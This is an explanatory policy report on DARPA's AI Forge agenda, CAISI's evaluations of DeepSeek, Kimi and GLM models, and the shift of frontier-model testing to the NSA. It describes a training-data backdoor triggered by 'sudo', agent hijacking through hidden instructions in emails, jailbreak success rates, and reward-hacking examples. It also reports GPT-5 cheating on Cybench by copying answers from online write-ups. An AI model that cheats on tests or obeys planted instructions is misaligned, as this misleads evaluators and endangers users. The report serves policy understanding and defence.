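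| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where every part of an AI system came from | Defend against attackers who probe a system and adapt |
| Produce reliable explanations automatically | Contain agents within set permissions | Keep a group of agents working when an attacker has subverted some of them |
| Explain how agents plan and act | Correct an agent's behaviour while it is running | Protect systems that keep learning while in use |
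| Judge AI-produced science that is beyond human experts | Design tests that predict performance in real use | Agree on credible measures of robustness |

The first interpretability challenge is to distinguish what causes a model's output from what only correlates with it. Suppose a model labels some trucks in aerial photographs as military. Many current methods would show only that the label correlates with certain features, such as a canvas roof. To find the cause, researchers could suppress the model's internal signal for canvas and see whether the label changes. If the label stays the same, but changes when they suppress the signal for a muddy road, the model has learned to associate military trucks with muddy roads, and an operator would know not to trust its labels in a desert.

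The second is about failures that take a long time to appear. For example, an agent managing spare parts for an airbase might order four hundred wheels in its sixth week, when the base needs forty, because it processed a misprinted delivery note in its first week. DARPA wants methods for tracing such an error from records of the agent's behaviour alone. Investigators would need these methods whenever the armed forces use a commercial model whose internals they are not allowed to see.

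The first control challenge covers two ways a system can end up with the wrong goal. In one, the designers reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for every delivery marked complete may learn to mark deliveries complete before they arrive. In the other, the agent learns something that works in training but fails elsewhere. It might learn in peacetime to choose the shortest road, and keep choosing it after the road comes under fire. DARPA wants models that can detect when they are outside their competence and stop to ask a person, and it wants researchers to supply evidence that the models do this.

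In the containment challenge, an agent might, for example, work with both secret and unclassified files. It must not carry a secret into an unclassified report, accidentally or otherwise. DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy and to design an enclosure that limits its actions and the flow of information. Checking every action in advance could be too slow, so DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions might need prior approval, while monitors review the rest afterwards.

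The challenge on training data is backed by an experiment in which researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic added documents to a model's training data. The documents paired the word "sudo", a common computer command, with gibberish, and the trained model then produced gibberish whenever the word appeared. ExecutiveGov reports that 250 such documents were enough regardless of the model's size. An attacker might plant a trigger that makes a model overlook one type of aircraft. Nobody can inspect everything in a training set drawn from the internet, so DARPA wants ways to limit the damage and detect the effects even when the bad documents are never found.

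### How universities get the money

The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the forum through which universities apply, and the company GovSignals runs the forum's online platform. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, Riverside Research publishes a call for proposals, and each university may submit one short proposal on one challenge. A Governing Council picks some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, which negotiate subcontracts with Riverside Research. Each winning project, or "Project Venture", lasts twelve months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

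In the first round, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and the university's overheads, which is enough for a small team. That limit excludes hardware and cloud costs, and teams estimate separately what computing or model credits they need. Access to computing could matter as much as the money, because few universities can afford to experiment at the scale of the leading companies.

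The arrangement, however, may not suit all interpretability research. Credits for a commercial model normally let researchers query it but not inspect its internals. Teams that want to look inside a model for the causes of its behaviour may have to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published, unless a company gives them deeper access. The Federation of American Scientists had argued for research agreements with both AI companies and interpretability organisations. AI Forge involves the companies directly, but an interpretability nonprofit can take part only as a university's partner and with Riverside Research's approval.

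Only American universities and military academies can lead projects, and the national laboratories cannot take part. Lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents and must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Other foreign researchers can join with approval. Each university can submit only one proposal, so MIT and Berkeley, which have many researchers in these fields, get the same number of entries as a college with one interested professor. This limit spreads the opportunity widely but may keep out some of the strongest ideas.

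GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors. Only NSF and CAISI are civilian, and the others include the Army, Navy and Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and IARPA. The research is still meant to be public. The rules require "fundamental research", which researchers can normally publish, and teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences.

Many universities showed interest. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information in June 2026, and GovSignals later counted 129 participating institutions. The figures are so close that "participating" may mean little more than having responded.

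No research had visibly started by late August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, when GovSignals showed no active projects or published results. The first round had closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, so the council may have been judging proposals or Riverside Research may have been negotiating contracts. Each project lasts a year, so results from the first round are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

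### The second agenda

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and had done so by autumn. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round, down from fifteen, and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance. Assurance here means giving good grounds to trust a system on a particular mission, and to keep trusting it as conditions change.

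The new area mostly regroups earlier challenges. One of its two challenges is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, which DARPA had previously listed under interpretability. The other, to maintain "defensible mission assurance over time", resembles the earlier control challenge on tests that predict real performance.

The control area changed more. AI systems that do scientific research on their own now have a separate challenge, called "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". In June, DARPA had mentioned them as one use for containment and warned about an "AI scientist" that exhibits "rogue behavior". The earlier challenges on groups of agents, systems that keep learning, and recording where components came from no longer have separate headings, although they could fit within the broader ones that remain.

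The page lists 23 October 2026 as the publication date for the next schedule. It also refers to CAISI, one of the programme's partners, by the name it took in the autumn (CAISSI for short), so the programme has continued since that latest renaming.

### What safety researchers mean by the same words

Safety researchers would recognise most of this agenda, and some of it covers topics that the Action Plan left out, such as technical alignment and the evasion of human control. DARPA warns of "internal misalignment", in which an agent's learned goals diverge from what its operator intends. It wants tests for deception, and it recognises that capable agents may learn to tell when they are being tested and behave differently. It also wants to lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control" over more capable future systems.

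This is good evidence that research can keep its AI safety content under a new label. The drafters justified the research by its usefulness to the armed forces, but the people who then had to design a research programme found that they needed AI safety concepts to do it. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), published six weeks before the plan, also made a practical case for similar research, on the grounds that governments and businesses need confidence in AI before they will adopt it.

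Many safety researchers use "AI control" for measures that would still work if a model were deliberately acting against its operators. DARPA defines it more broadly, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". In AI Forge, control therefore includes giving a model the right goals, which safety researchers would usually call alignment. The containment challenge is closer to the narrower meaning because it starts from the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy.

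In interpretability, a safety researcher might study a model's internals to learn whether it is deceiving its developers, or simply to understand how such models work. DARPA includes this kind of research but wants "operational" results, meaning explanations that help a particular user make a decision. An analyst and a maintenance engineer would need different explanations. DARPA also warns that automatic explanations can be fluent but wrong, which could lead people to trust a system too much.

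On robustness, safety researchers often worry about people who trick a model into helping them do harm, such as by explaining how to make a weapon. DARPA is more concerned with enemies attacking systems the United States relies on. The defences overlap, since both types of attacker may probe a model repeatedly for weaknesses. But a method that keeps a military system running under attack may do nothing to stop someone from misusing a chatbot.

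The national security purpose has some advantages. Military planners are used to intelligent opponents, so the agenda treats sabotage as a serious risk at every stage from training to use. They also have to certify equipment before anyone's life depends on it, so they need stronger evidence than a good score on a standard test. The national security purpose also draws attention to problems that companies might neglect. In July 2025 Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told the institute he wanted the programme to include interactions between multiple agents. DARPA made that one of its fifteen challenges.

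Because of the same purpose, DARPA has also decided some questions in advance. In the challenge on systems that keep learning while in use, it accepts that an enemy could gradually corrupt such a system, but "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. Researchers are asked to make this kind of learning safer, and they have no obvious place to argue that the armed forces should avoid it altogether. DARPA also wants containment and correction that do not reduce a mission's effectiveness, whereas a safety researcher might accept a large loss of performance in return for a much safer system. However, DARPA also wants evidence that would help officials decide whether to approve a system, and that evidence could lead them to reject it.

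A larger limitation is that nearly everything in the agenda depends on the operator's intent. A perfectly controlled system does what its operator wants, even if that is illegal or cruel. None of the fifteen challenges directly addresses this possibility, which is a matter for law and policy more than for engineering. Complete success in AI Forge would therefore make AI safer for the people who use it, but not necessarily for everyone else.

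O'Brien and his colleague Oliver Guest raised a different objection from IAPS's. They argued that the Action Plan's focus on beating China downplays a danger both countries share, which is that powerful AI systems could operate outside any human's control. They suggested the two governments might agree on common safeguards, such as keeping AI systems' written reasoning in human language so that people can read it. A DARPA programme can't negotiate such an agreement, but its open-source rules mean Chinese developers could use its results as freely as American ones. That would help with the shared danger, even though it does little for American dominance.

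## What did the plan want frontier models tested for, and what did the tests find?

The White House wanted CAISI to test American and foreign AI models for different things. With American frontier models, CAISI would work with the developers and other agencies to find out whether a model could help someone launch a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapon. With adversaries' models, it would look for security vulnerabilities, foreign influence and "backdoors and other malicious behavior", particularly where American companies use the models in critical infrastructure. The plan's section on free speech adds tests for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

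So the concern about American models is that they might help users cause harm, while the concern about Chinese models is mainly that they might harm their users. CAISI can see American models before release only if the companies are willing. Chinese developers give it no early access, but many publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), so CAISI can download and run those models like anyone else.

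Only the bullet on censorship in Chinese models mentions publishing results, with the qualifier "as appropriate". The White House did not tell CAISI what to do with its findings on American models. CAISI has published detailed reports on Chinese models, and most of its published figures for American models appear in those reports as comparisons.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the evaluation as a response to the plan. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights.

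The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, not through the company's online service. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and DeepSeek's app might behave differently.

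CAISI printed the scores below in December 2025, when it added a newer Chinese model to the comparison. They are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
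| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, on all eight tests. On Cybench, a hacking test, GPT-5 solved 84% more tasks than V3.1, and on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, Opus 4 solved 22% more. On MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, the best American score was barely a point higher. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that American models generally outperform DeepSeek by 20 to 80%, but that range fits only the hacking and software tests.

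The comparison in the table also depends on which American model one picks. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in science and in both mathematics contests. It beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking ones. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could not choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the DeepSeek model was often its stronger option.

CAISI's security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails,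 ran malware and stole login details. The ratio alone doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 60% and 5%, or 12% and 1%.

CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its training to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. On political questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones. The security news site iHLS reported that the set had 190 questions. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which CAISI took as a sign of rapid adoption. But people also download models to test or compare them, and a download count doesn't show whether a power company has one in its control room.

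### How fair was the comparison?

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the report to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's warning that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model", and that its measurements had known methodological limitations. The scores support CAISI's more careful account, though Lutnick's got more attention.

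The cost comparison is the weakest part of CAISI's evaluation. CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level across 13 performance benchmarks. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, pointed out that this comparison used the prices of the companies' online services, whereas anyone can install DeepSeek's models locally. Running them locally takes expensive hardware, but a comparison of online prices is of little use to a hospital that already owns the hardware or cannot send patient records to an outside company.

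Running DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights could also have affected the security results. A company may surround its model with filters that catch malicious requests, and these don't come with the download. CAISI warned in a later report that testing through developers' online services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Filters alone probably don't explain a gap as wide as 94% against 8%, but the comparison is still partly between a Chinese model without its surrounding filters and an American product.

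None of CAISI's main findings about DeepSeek concerns backdoors, although the White House had named them as something to test for. A model that follows any stranger's hidden instructions is poorly defended, but that doesn't mean its developer planted a secret trigger. Benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such a trigger because the model behaves normally until someone uses it. Examining the model's internals is more promising, but it depends on the interpretability research that AI Forge had not yet begun to fund.

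### Kimi, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, while on CVE-Bench Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by a point on one mathematics contest.

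CAISI tested Kimi with an expanded set of political questions in four languages. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party talking points in the test, similar to R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that tested the model only in English would therefore miss most of this agreement. CAISI also found that few people had adopted Kimi. After a month, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

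By the time CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that April, it had a method for putting all the results on one scale. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the whole table of successes and failures. It uses the simplest version of the method, so when models attempt the same tasks, their ratings depend on how many they solve in each benchmark, not on whether they solve the hard ones. CAISI reports ability on a chess-style scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task.

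V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, and so about eight months behind the American frontier.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Those results differ from CAISI's largely because of the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests but fell behind on tests of abstract reasoning, hacking and one kind of programming. The programming test, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, the scores were 74% and 81%.

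CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot have trained their models on its tasks. Leaked answers may explain why DeepSeek's V4 Pro looks better on the public test, though PortBench may instead require skills that the model lacks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, which is a good safeguard against picking ones that favor American models. But its choice to weight five subjects equally affects the result, since giving more weight to mathematics and science would shorten the measured lag.

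CAISI also reversed its earlier conclusion on price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI judged comparable. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI probably would not have published this finding if it were simply producing arguments for American products.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

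In ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests, a model must build the most powerful attack it can using a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For these capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without their outer layer of safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what they could do.

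GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits without giving a reason. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It resisted hijacking much better than one might have expected from the 2025 DeepSeek results. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the American closed models. In autumn 2025 the evidence supported the general claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack, but less than a year later it no longer did.

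### Do American models show what adversaries will soon have?

These results also bear on the White House's main argument for testing American models, that their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The preview is useful only if the American lead is long enough to leave time to act, but short enough that the forecast can still guide decisions. CAISI's estimates of that lead, eight months over V4 Pro and four to six over GLM-5.2, are within the useful range. An official who learned in February 2026 what Opus 4.6 could do in hacking had about four months before anyone could download a model of similar skill. That is long enough to fix flaws in important software, but not to rebuild old control systems in water plants.

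The argument also assumes that foreign developers will acquire the same abilities in roughly the same order, and the evidence for this is mixed. Kimi K2 Thinking matched GPT-5 at school mathematics but solved little more than half as many of the Cybench hacking exercises, so the lag varies too much between subjects for a single figure to describe it. And if a foreign government trained a specialised model for weapons design, tests of American general-purpose models might give no warning of it.

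The danger from a model also depends on who can use it and with what safeguards, so a preview of its abilities is not enough to predict the danger. OpenAI or Anthropic can block a user or tighten a filter, but GLM-5.2's developer cannot do that for copies running on other people's machines, and CAISI notes that users can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether. So when an open-weight model catches up with an American one, the risk may be greater than when only the American company had the ability.

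If American models gain dangerous abilities months before any others, the danger during those months comes from American models, a consequence the plan does not mention. Criminals who want the best available help with hacking will turn to them first, and so will foreign spies who want to steal the weights. The American lead is therefore a good reason to make sure that someone fixes the problems the tests find, but the plan leaves that to developers.

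### Better tests

The DeepSeek reports depend on the quality of the tests, which the plan tries to improve in its section on an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem". Besides the NIST consortium, the plan recommends testing guidance for agencies, measurement research, testbeds, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare methods.

CAISI has made visible progress on measurement, for example in two documents that NIST lists. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results, because it changes what a score means. An AI model that solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises has scored 75% on those exercises, but whether it would solve 75% of similar ones depends on how the exercises were chosen and on luck. NIST AI 800-4 collects what practitioners and published studies report about the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after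 deployment.

CAISI has also studied how models cheat. NIST reports that in some runs of Cybench, GPT-5 found the answer in an online write-up of the exercise and submitted it. CAISI counted three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3, another OpenAI model, and none for the other models it checked, which included Opus 4 and two DeepSeek models. The cheating was too rare to explain GPT-5's lead of 33.5 percentage points over DeepSeek's V3.1. Even if the three cases were separate exercises, each attempted only once, they would account for at most 7.5 of those points. But as models get better at searching, such shortcuts could make a test useless, and testers can only catch them by reading records of what the model did.

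The clearest step on guidance for agencies is an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. Under the agreement, CAISI will help evaluate AI products that agencies obtain through a shared service called USAi. This is narrower than the plan's recommendation, which also covered testing whether agencies' systems comply with the law. NIST has separately announced a programme that it says gives researchers a "sequestered testbed", although the plan had assigned testbeds to the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

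The twice-yearly meetings should be the easiest of these recommendations to check, but NIST's news about CAISI does not show a regular series of them. Officials may well have met without announcing it, in which case the public cannot tell whether they followed the recommendation.

### What the government learned about American models

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, under Biden, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, which include most of the leading American developers.

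NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let the government test models before their release, assess them again afterwards and do joint research with the companies. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are useful because when a model refuses to write malware, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or was only trained to refuse, and someone may later find a way past the refusal. Testers can see what the model is able to do without safeguards, then test the normal version to see how much of that an ordinary user could reach.

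Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a nuclear weapons specialist, for instance, could judge whether a model's answer is right without revealing secrets to the company or the public. A month after the new agreements, Executive Order 14409 added a separate process for classified tests of hacking ability.

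Press reports often say that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, a figure that comes from this announcement. NIST wrote "more than 40 such evaluations" in a passage about tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so the figure is not a count of models tested before release. Several evaluations may concern one model, and the total may include the AI Safety Institute's work from 2024. NIST did not list the models or explain how it counted, so outsiders cannot check the number. It also said that some of the models were "state-of-the-art" and still unreleased, which suggests that companies give CAISI early access to some of their best models.

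NIST's announcement contains no results. Most of what CAISI has published about American models appears in its reports on Chinese ones. Those reports show, for example, that Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and that American models answered 8% of malicious requests under a jailbreak in 2025. These figures are useful, particularly on hacking, but they leave out most of what the White House wanted to know about weapons. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured how readily several American models answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore don't distinguish a model that gave confident but wrong answers from one that gave working instructions.

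There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If CAISI announced that a particular model was unusually good at explaining nerve agents, people who wanted to make them would know which model to use. Companies might also stop volunteering unreleased products if the results could embarrass them. But neither reason explains why NIST could not name the released models it had tested, or say how often the tests led a developer to change something. NIST says the agreements help to drive "voluntary product improvements", but nobody outside can judge whether they do without at least one example.

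The AI Safety Institute had been somewhat more open, announcing joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, even after reports of a halt to its publications in June. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's autumn name, still features that assessment as news.

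## Why did government testing of frontier models move out of public view in 2026?

In the AI Action Plan, the White House asked CAISI to test models for risks that included hacking ability. When a new model's hacking ability alarmed the government in spring 2026, other officials took over the testing, less than eleven months after the plan was published. They set up a classified test under the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's code-breaking and network security agency. They also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and kept the rules of the new system secret.

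### From Mythos to the executive order

The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic held back its full release and at first gave it only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security vulnerabilities. Attackers could use such a model for the same purpose, so who got it first mattered a great deal, and until then Anthropic had decided that itself.

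Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinated cybersecurity policy from the White House, wanted testing to give more weight to security. David Sacks, who had signed the plan's introduction, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, no matter who ran it. The Wall Street Journal described this dispute in an article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

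The White House abandoned a first attempt at an executive order on 21 May. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to Gizmodo, but Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows at most 30. The order looks like a compromise, since it gives the security agencies the larger role that Bessent and Cairncross wanted but keeps the review short and lets companies decline it, which suits those who worried about delay.

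### How Executive Order 14409 works

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, 60 days to set up the new system. They had to build a classified "benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers.

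A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities, as measured by the benchmark, pass a threshold. The agencies might, for example, run a model against a copy of a government network, count how many machines it takes over, and set the threshold at a certain number. The real tests and threshold are secret, so a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered.

The director of the NSA has the deciding role, but the wording leaves unclear what the director decides. The agencies are to determine the threshold and share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the director then makes "such a determination". Read literally, that means the director sets the threshold. Senator Ted Budd took it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments, while the Federation of American Scientists took it to mean that the director both sets the standard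 and rules on each model. In practice the director may well do all three.

Developers can volunteer for any of three steps:

- They can ask the government whether a model they are still developing is a covered frontier model.
- If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

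The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September, and the public might get the model in November or not at all. Anthropic had already released Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. The order lets every developer follow a similar sequence, with the government getting access before the partners.

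Trump also kept participation voluntary. That section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits for new models. The order gives officials no power to delay a model's release or demand changes if they find that it is dangerously good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service noted that the system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that a government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers.

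The rest of the order is about defence against hackers. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA had to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The attorney general had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

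### How this differs from the plan

| | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, with other agencies and developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Who decides that a model needs special handling | Nobody; the plan has no threshold | The NSA director |
| Risks in American models | Cyberattacks and CBRNE weapons | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Foreign models | Backdoors, foreign influence, censorship and propaganda | No separate provision |
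| Early access | In partnership with developers, with no set period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Publication | Tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, "as appropriate" | None required; agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Duties on companies | None | None |

The order never mentions CAISI. CAISI's parent body, NIST, must be consulted on the design of the system, but the NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department on the "determination". This is a large change for CAISI, which was supposed to be industry's main point of contact in the government.

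However, the two systems could have run side by side, because CAISI's own tests were meant to be unclassified. CAISI kept testing models and also has a role in the new framework. The order explains why a classified test now exists, but not why the unclassified reports had to stop.

The narrower range of risks could exclude some dangerous models. Suppose a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. It would fall below the threshold, so its developer would have no framework for giving the government 30 days with it or for choosing trusted partners. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, which cover biological risks, but the senior officials who now pay most attention to model testing would have no formal reason to look at it. The order most likely omits these risks because it was a response to Mythos, which alarmed people because of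 its hacking ability.

The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. The shift is not complete. Trump's 5 June memorandum on the use of AI for national security, NSPM-11, requires the AI that defence and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to the language of the plan's research section. However, according to the Hindustan Times reprint, the memorandum's passage on AI threats lists security officials but not CAISI.

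### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 9 June that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the new order. The White House had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but the White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not deny the report. She praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

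There are two explanations for the halt, and both may be true. One is that the administration had become more afraid of what models could do. Gizmodo linked the decision to concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The other is that officials were fighting over control of testing. Some officials told the Journal they saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and they resented an order that seemed to give CAISI's existing work to a new group. The fight over control better explains why CAISI took down a notice about which companies it works with, because fear of dangerous models is a good reason to keep some findings secret but does not obviously require removing that notice.

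OpenAI sided with CAISI, calling for the unit to have more resources and responsibilities and discussing with administration officials the importance of preserving its power. A company might well prefer a civilian tester it already knows to a spy agency. Analysts told the Journal that developers might have to rethink their release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release.

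The halt was partial. In July CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of Moonshot AI's newer model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

In a letter of 13 August, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship. That was the subject on which the plan had specifically mentioned publication. Officials worried about helping hackers would have little reason to withhold results on how often a model repeats Communist Party talking points. By November CAISI seems to have stopped releasing even its cyber reports, since Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that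 the unit had stopped publishing its research.

The public lost less information about tests of American models because it had never received much. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, when the Trump administration intervened. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the administration directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.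 It presumably could not quickly check every user's nationality.

The government used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from reaching foreign rivals. The clause against licensing in Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this, because it applies only to what that section of the order authorises and does not limit other powers. The review is voluntary, but the government can still ban a company's model whether the company passes the review or skips it.

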